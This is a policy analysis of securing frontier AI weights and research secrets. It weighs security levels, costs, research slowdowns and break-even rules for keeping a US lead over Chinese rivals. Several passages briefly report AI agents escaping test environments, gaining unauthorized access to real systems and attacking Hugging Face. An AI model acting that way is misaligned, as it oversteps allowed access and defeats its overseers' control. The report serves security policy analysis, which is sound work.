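A 10-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through the 1.3-megabyte-per-second cap in less than a hundredth of a second, and a cap low enough to stop it would also stop nearly all research.

Dean's security forecast for the AI 2027 scenario therefore splits RAND's scale into one for model weights and one for secrets. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of preventing the attacker matched to that level from stealing its frontier model within two months. It reaches the same level for secrets if it has the same chance of preventing that attacker from getting 1 kilobyte of the 10 most valuable kilobytes the developer produced in the past month. Dean says stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but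 his own figures, 1 kilobyte for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights, differ by a factor of two billion.

He expects protection for secrets to come later than protection for weights. In his forecast, the leading US company reaches the top level for weights about 12 months after a top-priority government effort begins in 2027, but doesn't reach it for secrets until 2028. To protect secrets at that level, the company moves researchers to isolated sites and uses very capable AI to watch them.

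The number of people with access also matters. Dean expects automation to cut it from 2,000 to 200 and finally to about 100. He assumes that roughly 0.5 percent of these people are initially leaking to the other side, a rate he considers consistent with the Manhattan Project, and that the share peaks at 1 percent in 2026.

These are a forecaster's assumptions, and nobody has counted the real spies, but they show why a smaller staff helps and why it may not be enough. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of being a spy, the chance of having at least one spy would be 87 percent in a group of 200 and 63 percent in a group of 100. One spy could be enough to leak a 1-kilobyte secret, which is about half a page of text.

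Some protections for secrets are cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack. Experts thought even amateurs could use several of them, such as exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Companies can reduce those risks by encrypting disks, training staff, following proper exit procedures and sharing sensitive work only with people who need it. The researchers consider these second-level measures a high-value investment because most add little cost.

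The cost rises when the attacker is a state, which can place a recruit on the staff, draw a researcher into conversation at a conference or photograph a screen through a window. The study's countermeasures include shielded and soundproofed rooms, limits on travel and strict compartmentalization of information. A developer must pay for these on top of protecting its weights, because someone who steals a model can learn some of the methods behind it.

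A developer can save money by choosing which secrets to protect. Outsiders can work out some methods by studying a finished product, so compartmentalizing those methods does little good. Other methods are valuable for only a few weeks before a rival finds them independently. The developer could restrict discussion of a new method for that long and then let everyone use it, which would be much less disruptive than permanent compartments.

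### A ranking by value

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rank the measures within each level, because the best order depends on the company. The ranking below is for a developer that expects states to target it. It is based on judgment and runs from the most protection for a given burden to the least.

| Rank | Measure | Mainly protects | Main burden | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
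| 1 | Fewer people with access, fewer copies, basic security | Both | Some staff time | Blocks routes open even to amateurs |
| 2 | Bandwidth cap on internal research | Weights | Summarizing large outputs, possibly single-site training | Still works if an attacker controls the software |
| 3 | Guards and exit searches at data centers | Weights | Yearly spending | Makes it harder to carry out a drive, and affects few researchers |
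| 4 | Vetting people with the most access | Both | Months of waiting for new staff | Insiders can get past many technical barriers |
| 5 | Confidential computing | Weights | Usually 1–8% of speed when running models with well-tuned software, 10–30% in training tests | Good value for inference, but today's chips leave gaps |
| 6 | Air gap and signed code around the weights | Weights | A wait for each change of code | Strong protection, but slows the most experimental work |
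| 7 | Shielded rooms and racks | Both | Potentially billions of dollars | Little effect on research speed, but stops only specialized attacks |
| 8 | Air gap and secure desks for all researchers | Secrets | Everyone's daily work | Protects files and screens, but not what people remember |
| 9 | Strict compartments | Secrets | Lost collaboration | Limits what one spy can learn, but also what colleagues can |

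The top four positions are fairly certain, because these measures either block common attacks or don't affect most researchers. The order of the rest depends more on the developer. Shielding would move up for a company that has plenty of money but little time. Confidential computing would move down for one that is short of chips and uses most of them for training.

Strict compartments rank last because they hinder research, although they may be the only good defense against a spy on the staff. A developer might reasonably rank them higher if it had a single method worth more than any of its models and could confine that method to a small team.

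The measures also depend on one another. A bandwidth cap does little good if anyone can carry a drive out of the building, so a developer that bought only the first two items would get less protection than their ranks suggest.

### Preparing now and paying later

A developer can buy the cheap measures immediately and postpone the ones that slow research most. Nevo wants the United States to develop everything SL5 requires without necessarily deploying it all. He calls this "optionality" and says it doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

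The SL5 Task Force has the same goal but has given different timelines for it. In May 2025, Thiergart said the aim was to give US developers the option of deploying SL5 within three years. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues adds that a developer should be able to activate it within six months of choosing to. The SL5 Task Force's page gives three to six months, and her Institute for Security and Technology biography, *Lisa Thiergart*, gives one to three months. No developer has tested any of these goals.

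Waiting to adopt SL5 could save a lot of research time. Suppose SL5 slows research by 25 percent and, over the next three years, a developer turns out to need it only in the third. The developer would lose the equivalent of nine months' work by adopting SL5 immediately, but only three months' by waiting until the third year.

Waiting would save much less money, because most of the one-time spending has to come early. If a secure building takes two years and moving in takes another six months, a developer that wants to reach SL5 by the end of 2029 has to start building by the middle of 2027. The schedule for chips is even less flexible, since a manufacturer has to include the security features while designing them.

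Vetting also has to start early. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, about two months longer than the whole activation period in the draft standard. A private system might be faster, but the company would first have to hire and train people to run it. The company would also have to screen researchers before it knew whether it would ever need SL5.

The measures that can wait are mostly working rules, such as the ban on interactive coding, the escorts and the strictest compartments. These rules are easy to write but burdensome to follow. A developer would still have to rehearse them, perhaps by having one team work under the full rules for a month. Otherwise it would discover only on the day the rules took effect that important software doesn't run without the internet.

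Nevo's claim that preparation doesn't slow progress is therefore mostly right, but staff are scarce, and engineers who prepare for SL5 can't spend that time on protections their company needs today. Anthropic postponed its study of isolated research because it wanted the same people and money for other security work.

### Would the option come too late?

A developer that keeps SL5 in reserve might not activate it in time. Closing the network doesn't recover weights that a state has already copied. The state may also have recruited staff or altered equipment that the developer then moves into its new facility. The developer would have to inspect the hardware, vet the people and check the models again before it could trust them.

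In Dean's scenario, the leading US company tightens its security to the fourth level only after China has stolen its best model in early 2027. He allows a year for the move from the third level to the fifth, twice the six months in the draft standard, though the company hasn't spent years preparing.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 also suggests that six months would be tight. Six weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was still holding back some small experiments until it could move them to safer environments. Those environments were much less demanding than SL5, and the staff didn't have to change buildings.

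The option may not be ready when a developer needs it. According to the task force's recruitment page at MATS, the technology will be needed within one to two years, while the draft standard's target is 2028 or 2029. Nevo wrote in 2025 that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from states, the country would still be years away from being able to do so.

A developer can reduce the danger by deciding in advance what will trigger SL5 activation. The trigger should be based on model capabilities rather than a detected theft, because a successful theft may go unnoticed. It should also come early enough for activation to finish before the protection is needed. If activation takes six months and the company expects its models to automate most AI research in a year, it has six months left to decide. Forecasts of AI progress are often wrong by more than six months, so a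 cautious company would activate SL5 early and accept that it might lose some research time unnecessarily.

Under Nevo's plan, the small pilot facilities he wants the government to build could serve as emergency sites for a model that turns out, after training, to need the strongest protection. The developer could move the weights there and keep running the model under guard, but couldn't train a successor there.

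## Would a developer that hardened alone fall behind its domestic rivals?

A developer that adopted SL4 or SL5 on its own would probably lose ground to its domestic rivals. How quickly would depend on its lead and on how much the security slowed its research. Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy with this problem in mind. It still promises to keep its current protections, which are roughly SL3, whatever other companies do. But since February 2026 it has said that the whole industry should adopt SL4 and that it can't promise to do so alone.

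### How long a lead would last

Suppose two developers improve their models at the same pace, and one is three months ahead. The leader then adopts security that slows its research by 10 percent, while its rival changes nothing. The leader now makes 0.9 months' worth of progress each month, so its lead shrinks by a tenth of a month every month and is gone after 30 months.

time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ slowdown

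| Lead at the start | 10% slowdown | 25% slowdown | 40% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| 3 months | 30 months | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 6 months | 60 months | 24 months | 15 months |

These figures are illustrative and hold only if the two developers would otherwise progress at the same speed. A developer that was already 11 percent faster than its rival could accept a 10 percent slowdown and keep its lead. A one-time pause, like OpenAI's first one in 2026, shortens a lead by two weeks but causes no further delay.

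Leads disappear sooner when the whole field speeds up. According to AP (2026), an independent analysis found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If both developers in the example doubled their pace, a lead worth three months of work at the old pace would last 15 months instead of 30. And when AI models do much of the research, a developer that fell behind would be using weaker models to do its research, so it could lose ground faster than the formula predicts.

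### Who pays and who benefits

The developer bears the whole slowdown, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the theft of a model would do $5 billion of expected harm, $1 billion of it to the developer and the rest to the public. Preventing the theft would cost the developer $1 billion in security spending and $2 billion in business lost to a faster rival. It would give up $3 billion to save $1 billion, so it has no commercial reason to act. Society would gain $4 billion, since the business that moves to the rival isn't lost to the economy.

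If both developers had to harden, neither would lose business to the other. Each would spend $1 billion to save $1 billion, and the public would be $8 billion better off. These numbers are invented, but Mitch and colleagues describe the same problem in other industries, where firms in competitive markets have often spent too little on security, especially when a breach would hurt outsiders more than the firm. Mitch and colleagues think AI developers may also hold back from investing in security if they believe their peers aren't investing.

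The example also assumes that each developer's security prevents a separate theft. A state that can't steal the best model may instead steal one from a rival that is three months behind. The hardened developer would then pay the full cost of its security, and the public would get about three months of protection. Electric utilities have a similar problem, since one company's neglect can destabilize the whole grid. The case against hardening alone is weaker for algorithmic secrets than for weights, because a rival may not have discovered the same methods.

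### Why Anthropic won't promise SL4 alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause development if its models reached the next level of danger before it had adequate protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic never clearly defined the later levels, but the next security standard corresponded to RAND's SL4. The policy at first allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", but its second version let the company relax its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

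Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause. The later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams.

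This is a prediction, since by the policy's own account no developer has yet been left behind in this way. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had put its ASL-3 protections in place alone and "at reasonable costs", but that the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Its example was RAND's judgment that SL5 isn't currently possible. That judgment is little help in assessing SL4, the standard Anthropic moved to its list of recommendations, and the announcement doesn't estimate what SL4 would cost. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the conclusion that it shouldn't slow down by itself.

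The old policy did get results at the lower level, and Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build stronger safeguards. The policy also concentrated security work on a few measures, especially caps on outgoing data, which may have left less time for ordinary improvements. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much effort even ASL-3 had taken, according to Williams and Freund. They also report Anthropic's concern that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had passed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or a pause.

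In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what current models had done. By Anthropic's own reasoning, frontier developers should now have security close to SL4, but none has shown that it does. Anthropic itself plans more security research, monitoring, testing and published risk reports, but doesn't commit to any RAND level.

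That declaration is modest evidence for Karnofsky's view, because Anthropic might have been slower to make it if a pause had followed. It may still have come late, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. The review agrees with Anthropic, however, that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

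In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, as saying that employees told him Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions now that it doesn't have to stop without them, and he expects other companies to become less willing to make sacrifices. He still thinks dropping the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later.

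Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favorable, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they too fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would suit security well because the company could keep it without knowing whether SL4 was achievable.

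Instead, Anthropic publishes goals and reports its progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that it finished an automated system for testing its safeguards against misuse almost three months early but postponed its study of isolated research.

Version 3.4 also contains two promises to delay AI development, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and it needs time to match them. These conditions are hard to meet. A three-month lead would hardly prove that no competitor was close, and one careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second promise.

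### Can security pay for itself?

Anthropic's argument would be weaker if security brought a developer enough private benefits to offset the slowdown. The clearest benefit is keeping methods from competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in cuts it said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic presumably values these secrets highly, since it accepted a less convincing public assessment to keep them. In July it also stopped promising its full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees access to at least 200 employees, so that it can restrict the most sensitive information.

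In the two-firm example, a 10 percent slowdown shrinks the leader's lead by 1.2 months each year. Security would make up for this if it stopped leaks that would otherwise save the rival 1.2 months of work a year. There is no public estimate of how much time leaks between US developers save.

However, a developer doesn't need SL4 to keep secrets from a US competitor. RAND puts industrial spies in the SL3 class, and a competitor can often learn more by hiring a researcher than by breaking into a network. Protecting trade secrets is a good commercial reason to reach SL3 and limit who knows the most valuable methods, but a weak reason to go further. This may be part of why Anthropic could implement ASL-3 alone but won't promise to do the same with SL4.

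Preventing incidents could be worth more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly attributes incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems to poor operational security. In three of them, a misconfigured test environment run by another company let the models reach the internet. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for weeks because its agents had escaped. If a developer would otherwise lose three weeks of training a year to such incidents, or about 6 percent of its time, security that prevented all of them would offset more than half of a 10 percent slowdown. But a developer could probably prevent many of these incidents with cheaper measures, such as checking its test environments, so this too is a better argument for good ordinary security than for SL4.

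There is less evidence about customers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a product for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to keep their data. The launch shows that Anthropic thinks businesses want security, but it doesn't show that the product has won sales. Customers also care most about their own data, which a developer can protect without isolating its research network.

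Government customers have more reason to worry about stolen or altered models, but their purchasing rules haven't rewarded developers for protecting research. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues noted that US agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services. The developers didn't have to apply the full set of government controls to the internal systems where they built the models, so spending billions on SL4 would have given a developer little advantage in selling to those agencies.

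Security might also help with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Customers, he says, sometimes have a similar effect. If this works for security, a developer that hardens first might not be alone for long. But Amodei gives no figures and doesn't mention security among these practices, and strict SL4 rules could drive researchers away. He also says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, which suggests that such benefits don't always cover the cost.

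Together, these benefits could plausibly pay for SL3 and parts of SL4, such as bandwidth caps. No public evidence shows that a developer has recovered the cost of going further.

### Spreading the burden

A security rule that applied to all domestic developers would address the problem directly, because a developer can't lose its lead to a domestic rival that slows down just as much. It could also make security cheaper. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers bound by a credible industry-wide system wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The saving would be small, though, because most of the requirements are driven by the threat from foreign states, which would remain outside the system.

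Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, electricity and health care. They conclude that common standards can make investing in security less of a competitive disadvantage, provided each firm trusts that its peers must meet them too. The US electricity industry's standards were voluntary at first, and some companies didn't fully follow them. The industry's standards body asked for legal powers, and Congress made the rules enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

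Rules without inspections did little better. US health regulators at first relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves, and later audits found widespread violations. The Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 showed that some lacked even basic protections, such as two-factor authentication. An AI developer that obeyed an unenforced rule would be in the same position as one that hardened alone. Inspecting a few frontier developers should be easier than inspecting more than a million health organizations, but the inspectors would need rare skills.

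The strictest system that Mitch and colleagues outline for AI would combine audits with government attack tests and fines. Its security goals would generally correspond to SL3 and SL4, so it would do little to equalize the burden of SL5 among developers. They suggest capping fines at, for example, 2 percent of a company's annual revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the cap would be $1 billion, less than the one-time spending in even the low budget for the $50 billion campus. Some developers might prefer to pay the fine, but the regulator could also suspend training, and that threat would probably matter more.

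The government could instead buy AI only from secure developers. In the version Mitch and colleagues describe, models for national security work such as law enforcement would need SL4, and models for Secret or Top Secret work would need SL5. The contracts would help the developers that met these requirements pay for the security. But a developer could turn down the contracts and use its faster research to win commercial customers. Strict requirements might also leave the government with few suppliers.

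Public funding helps pay for security but doesn't make up for lost research time. In the invented example, if the government paid the full $1 billion security cost, the developer would still give up $2 billion of business to save $1 billion. The government would also have to cover some of the lost business or require the rival to harden. Free services are easier to arrange. US agencies already run attack tests for defense contractors at no charge, and Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to such tests and to government vetting programs. Public funding also makes sense in principle because most of the people the security protects are not the developer's customers.

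Sharing facilities would reduce the cost of anything several developers can use at once. If four developers shared the $200 million that the low budget allows for design, software and testing, each would pay $50 million. They would save less on buildings, since each would still need its own space. They would also have to keep their secrets from each other, a requirement that doubled the price of one renovation in the Joint Security Commission's review. The government-owned sites that Nevo proposes could hold models from several companies, but the companies' researchers would still work under the rules that slow them down.

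A limit on the pace of AI progress could remove more of the competitive penalty. Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside each company, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and more general pacing of frontier AI. None is specifically about theft, though risk assessments could cover it. If the law held every developer to 80 percent of its possible pace, a developer that security had slowed by 10 percent could still reach the limit and would not fall behind its rivals. However, the evaluators would add to the security burden because they would have access similar to employees' and would need vetting.

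### The effect on smaller companies

The same rules burden a small developer more than a large one, because many security costs don't fall in proportion to a company's size. The low budget includes $180 million a year for guards, vetting, engineers and red teams. That is about 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but 18 percent for one with $1 billion. The smaller company would need fewer guards and engineers, but probably more than one-fiftieth as many.

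Mitch and colleagues found this problem in defense contracting. Many small businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, described the rules for classified information and cybersecurity as a serious barrier. They often had no in-house security team, and after the initial work they had to keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training. Some gave up defense work or never started. Where the government couldn't relax the rules, it offered free advice and training. Small health care providers also struggled with required risk assessments.

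A contractor that finds the rules too expensive can look for other customers. Under a mandatory AI standard, a developer in the same position would have to stop building the most capable models. The largest companies might then gain from the rules even though they paid the most, because they would face less competition.

To limit this, Mitch and colleagues suggest basing the requirements on the computing power used for training. Only developers that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model would have to defend it against states, and those below 10²³ would mainly have to register their models and certify their own compliance. This would spare most small companies, but as algorithms improve, a developer below the upper limit could build a model that a state wanted to steal. The regulator would have to keep lowering that limit, which would bring in more small companies, or leave such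 models less protected, which would reduce the value of everyone else's security.

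## Does the slowdown cost more lead over foreign rivals than theft would?

The slowdown would probably lose a developer more of its lead than theft would if it put all its research under SL5, but probably not if it added only the cheaper protections for its weights. In the example below, where a developer has a six-month lead and hardening greatly reduces the risk of theft, hardening preserves lead only if it slows research by less than 10 percent over two years. Full SL5 might slow it by 15 to 40 percent. The answer could change if a rival could steal one model after another, or if a chip shortage kept the rival from catching up in other ways.

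The rivals are mainly Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. The argument against hardening security is that these companies keep working while American researchers wait for approvals. AI Frontiers counters that a US company building very powerful AI without adequate security is in effect handing it to the country's adversaries. The losses from delay and from theft can both be expressed in months of lead, which makes them easier to compare.

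### A break-even rule

Hardening preserves lead if:

fall in the probability of theft × lead that theft would erase > slowdown × period

Suppose hardening cuts the chance of a theft over two years from 60 percent to 20 percent, and a theft would erase a six-month lead. Hardening then saves 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 months, of lead on average. A 10 percent slowdown over the same 24 months also loses 2.4 months, so hardening saves more lead than it loses if the slowdown is below 10 percent.

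The table gives the break-even slowdown for other illustrative inputs, again over two years.

| Lead that theft would erase | Risk falls by 20 points | Risk falls by 40 points | Risk falls by 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7% | 3.3% | 5% |
| 4 months | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 6 months | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 9 months | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |

Only the most favorable cases in the table reach the bottom of the 15 to 40 percent range. Measures with smaller slowdowns easily save more lead time than they lose. A bandwidth cap that slowed research by 2 percent would lose about half a month over two years, but it would save an expected 1.2 months if it cut the risk of losing a six-month lead by 20 percentage points.

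The rule is only approximate. It treats a certain loss of 2.4 months as equal to a 40 percent chance of losing six, but a government that most feared losing its whole lead might accept a larger slowdown. The break-even slowdown also depends on when the theft happens. If it happens at the end of the two years, the slowdown has already used up part of the lead, so there is less to steal, and the break-even slowdown in the example rises to 12.5 percent.

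### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models range from a couple of weeks to more than a year. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, found that DeepSeek V4, one of the leading Chinese models, trails the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

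Much of the disagreement concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that US policymakers had previously taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*.

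| Comparison with the best US or closed models | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models in general | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI, in Digital Watch |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | A couple of weeks | Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |
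| Best open-weight models from any country | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

The lowest estimate is hard to defend. K3 came third in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, notes that such comparisons omitted Anthropic's unreleased Mythos. Even among the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). The British and American testing institutes found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

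Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for the lead in released models, but a thief would want the developer's best unreleased model. If that model is three months ahead of anything on sale, stealing it would erase a lead of seven to eleven months.

The gap may also be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This forecast depends partly on US chip controls that had just taken effect.

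### How likely is a theft?

The probability of theft is the least certain input. The best-known cases involve methods or models' answers rather than weights. In January 2026, for example, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. But a state that copied a model's weights would try to keep the theft secret, so we can infer little from the lack of a public case about how often it happens.

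The 60 percent in the example could be realistic, given that frontier developers' defenses are roughly at SL3 and leading state agencies can beat SL3. If a developer produces four major models in two years and each has a 20 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one is 59 percent. Cutting the risk for each model to 5 percent lowers that chance to 19 percent. These figures rest on assumptions, and nobody has measured either theft rate.

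The reduction in risk from hardening is just as uncertain. If RAND's most pessimistic experts are right and hardening lowers the risk only from 60 to 50 percent, the break-even slowdown in the example is 2.5 percent, and almost nothing beyond good ordinary security would be worth the lead it would lose.

### How long does a stolen model stay useful?

New models appear so quickly that a stolen one soon becomes dated. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. Even the best model, if stolen in July, would have fallen behind newer ones by autumn.

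A rival six months behind would expect to match the stolen model with its own work six months after the theft. If it had only run the stolen model, the original gap would then return. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the two years, there is only a one-in-four chance that it happens in the last six months and still affects the gap at the end.

The gain lasts longer if the thief can build on the stolen model. It could train its own models on unlimited answers from the stolen one, with no risk of losing its account, and study it for clues to how the developer made it. It could also use copies of it to do AI research. This matters most if AI can do much of the research, because a temporary gain in capability would then speed up the thief's later work.

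Stolen methods can help a rival for longer than stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think stolen methods could compress years of progress for an adversary. If a stolen method erased a 12-month lead, the break-even slowdown in the example would be 20 percent. But methods are the most expensive thing to protect, so protecting them would probably cause a larger slowdown.

### Ways around a protected data center

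A rival can catch up without breaking in by training its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba.

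Companies do this on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running an even larger campaign from April 22 to June 5, 2026.

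Distillation can't copy everything a leading model does, and its importance is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reasons to favor their own account, since the official's supports tighter controls and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

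Some newer evidence suggests that distillation does matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date. One anonymous source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, a US developer can preserve some lead by policing its customers' accounts, which slows its own researchers far less than an air gap would.

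The break-even rule should therefore count only the gains a rival would not make without theft. If distillation and other routes would shrink a six-month lead to three months over the period, a theft would erase only the remaining three months, and the break-even slowdown in the example would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent.

Models the developer never sells, such as covered models under the draft SL5 standard, are an exception, because a rival would have no answers to copy. Stealing such a model would be worth more to the rival, but by not selling it the developer would give up the income from its best model.

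Rivals can also build on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these trail the leading closed models by about four months, so even a country with no frontier developer of its own could start about four months behind. On average, a theft would gain it only those four months, which puts the break-even slowdown at 6.7 percent.

Knowledge also leaves a company when researchers publish papers, change jobs or talk at conferences, and a guarded data center does little to prevent this. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

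A rival may come up with the same idea on its own. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. If 20 of them each had an independent 5 percent chance of discovering a particular method within a year, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. Real companies aren't independent, because they read the same papers, but they also learn from each other, for example by studying the open models that others release.

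### Why chip limits make theft worth more

A stolen model is worth most to a company without enough chips to train one itself. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that if the Chinese company Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer.

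If chip limits made a rival fall another three months behind each year, a six-month lead would grow to 12 months in two years. A theft at the end of that period would erase the whole lead, so the break-even slowdown under the simple rule would be 20 percent instead of 10. SL5 might then be worth the full slowdown it causes.

The same chip shortage also makes hardening less risky. If the shortage cuts a rival's progress to 90 percent of what it would otherwise be, a US developer can slow by 10 percent and keep its lead. Chip limits therefore strengthen the case for hardening in two ways, because a leak would give away more and a slowdown would lose less of the lead.

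This argument has limits. A rival still needs chips to run the stolen model, and would need a great many to run thousands of copies for research. Chinese companies will also have less need for stolen models if they keep doing well with fewer resources. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only 2.7 percent, although US private investment in AI was 23 times as large. Z.ai says its new GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion.

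Repeated theft would be more damaging than the single theft in the example. A model that becomes outdated in a few months is worth little to a thief who can break in only once, but a thief with permanent access could replace it with each new version. The developer would pay for every advance without getting further ahead. Even a US developer that worked twice as fast as its rival would have little lead, because the gap would no longer depend on the rival's own research.

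In that case, the developer should compare its whole future lead with the lead it would lose to the slowdown. If the developer whose six-month lead would grow to 12 months were certain to lose every new model without hardening, it would end the two years level with its rival. If hardening reliably stopped the thefts but slowed research by 25 percent, it would end six months ahead. But the developer doesn't know whether it has such an intruder, and hardening its network won't help if the intruder is a trusted member of staff.

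### Do Chinese developers carry the same burden?

The effect on the lead depends on the difference between the two sides' slowdowns. If security slowed an American developer by 15 percent and its Chinese rival by 5 percent, the lead would shrink as if the American had slowed by 10 percent and the rival hadn't slowed at all.

Chinese developers face some restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. At about the same time, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These restrictions make it harder for staff to attend foreign conferences or take jobs abroad, but they probably slow daily research much less than requiring signed code or escorts would.

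Pressure to do more may be growing. ABC News reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that people could use AI to find and exploit software flaws, and named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples. He was describing threats to China as a whole, and the report doesn't mention any new rules for AI developers.

For now, security probably burdens the leading Chinese companies less. Many of them release their models' weights, so they have no reason to guard a model once its weights are public. Moonshot planned to release the weights of K3 11 days after launching it. These companies still have unreleased models and private methods to protect, but a company that is behind has fewer secrets its rivals would want. If one of them took the lead, it would face the same choice as the American companies between slower research and a greater risk of theft.

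No public estimate exists of how much security slows any Chinese developer. An American developer is safest assuming that its rivals won't slow down much, which leaves the break-even figures unchanged.

### Sabotage and spread

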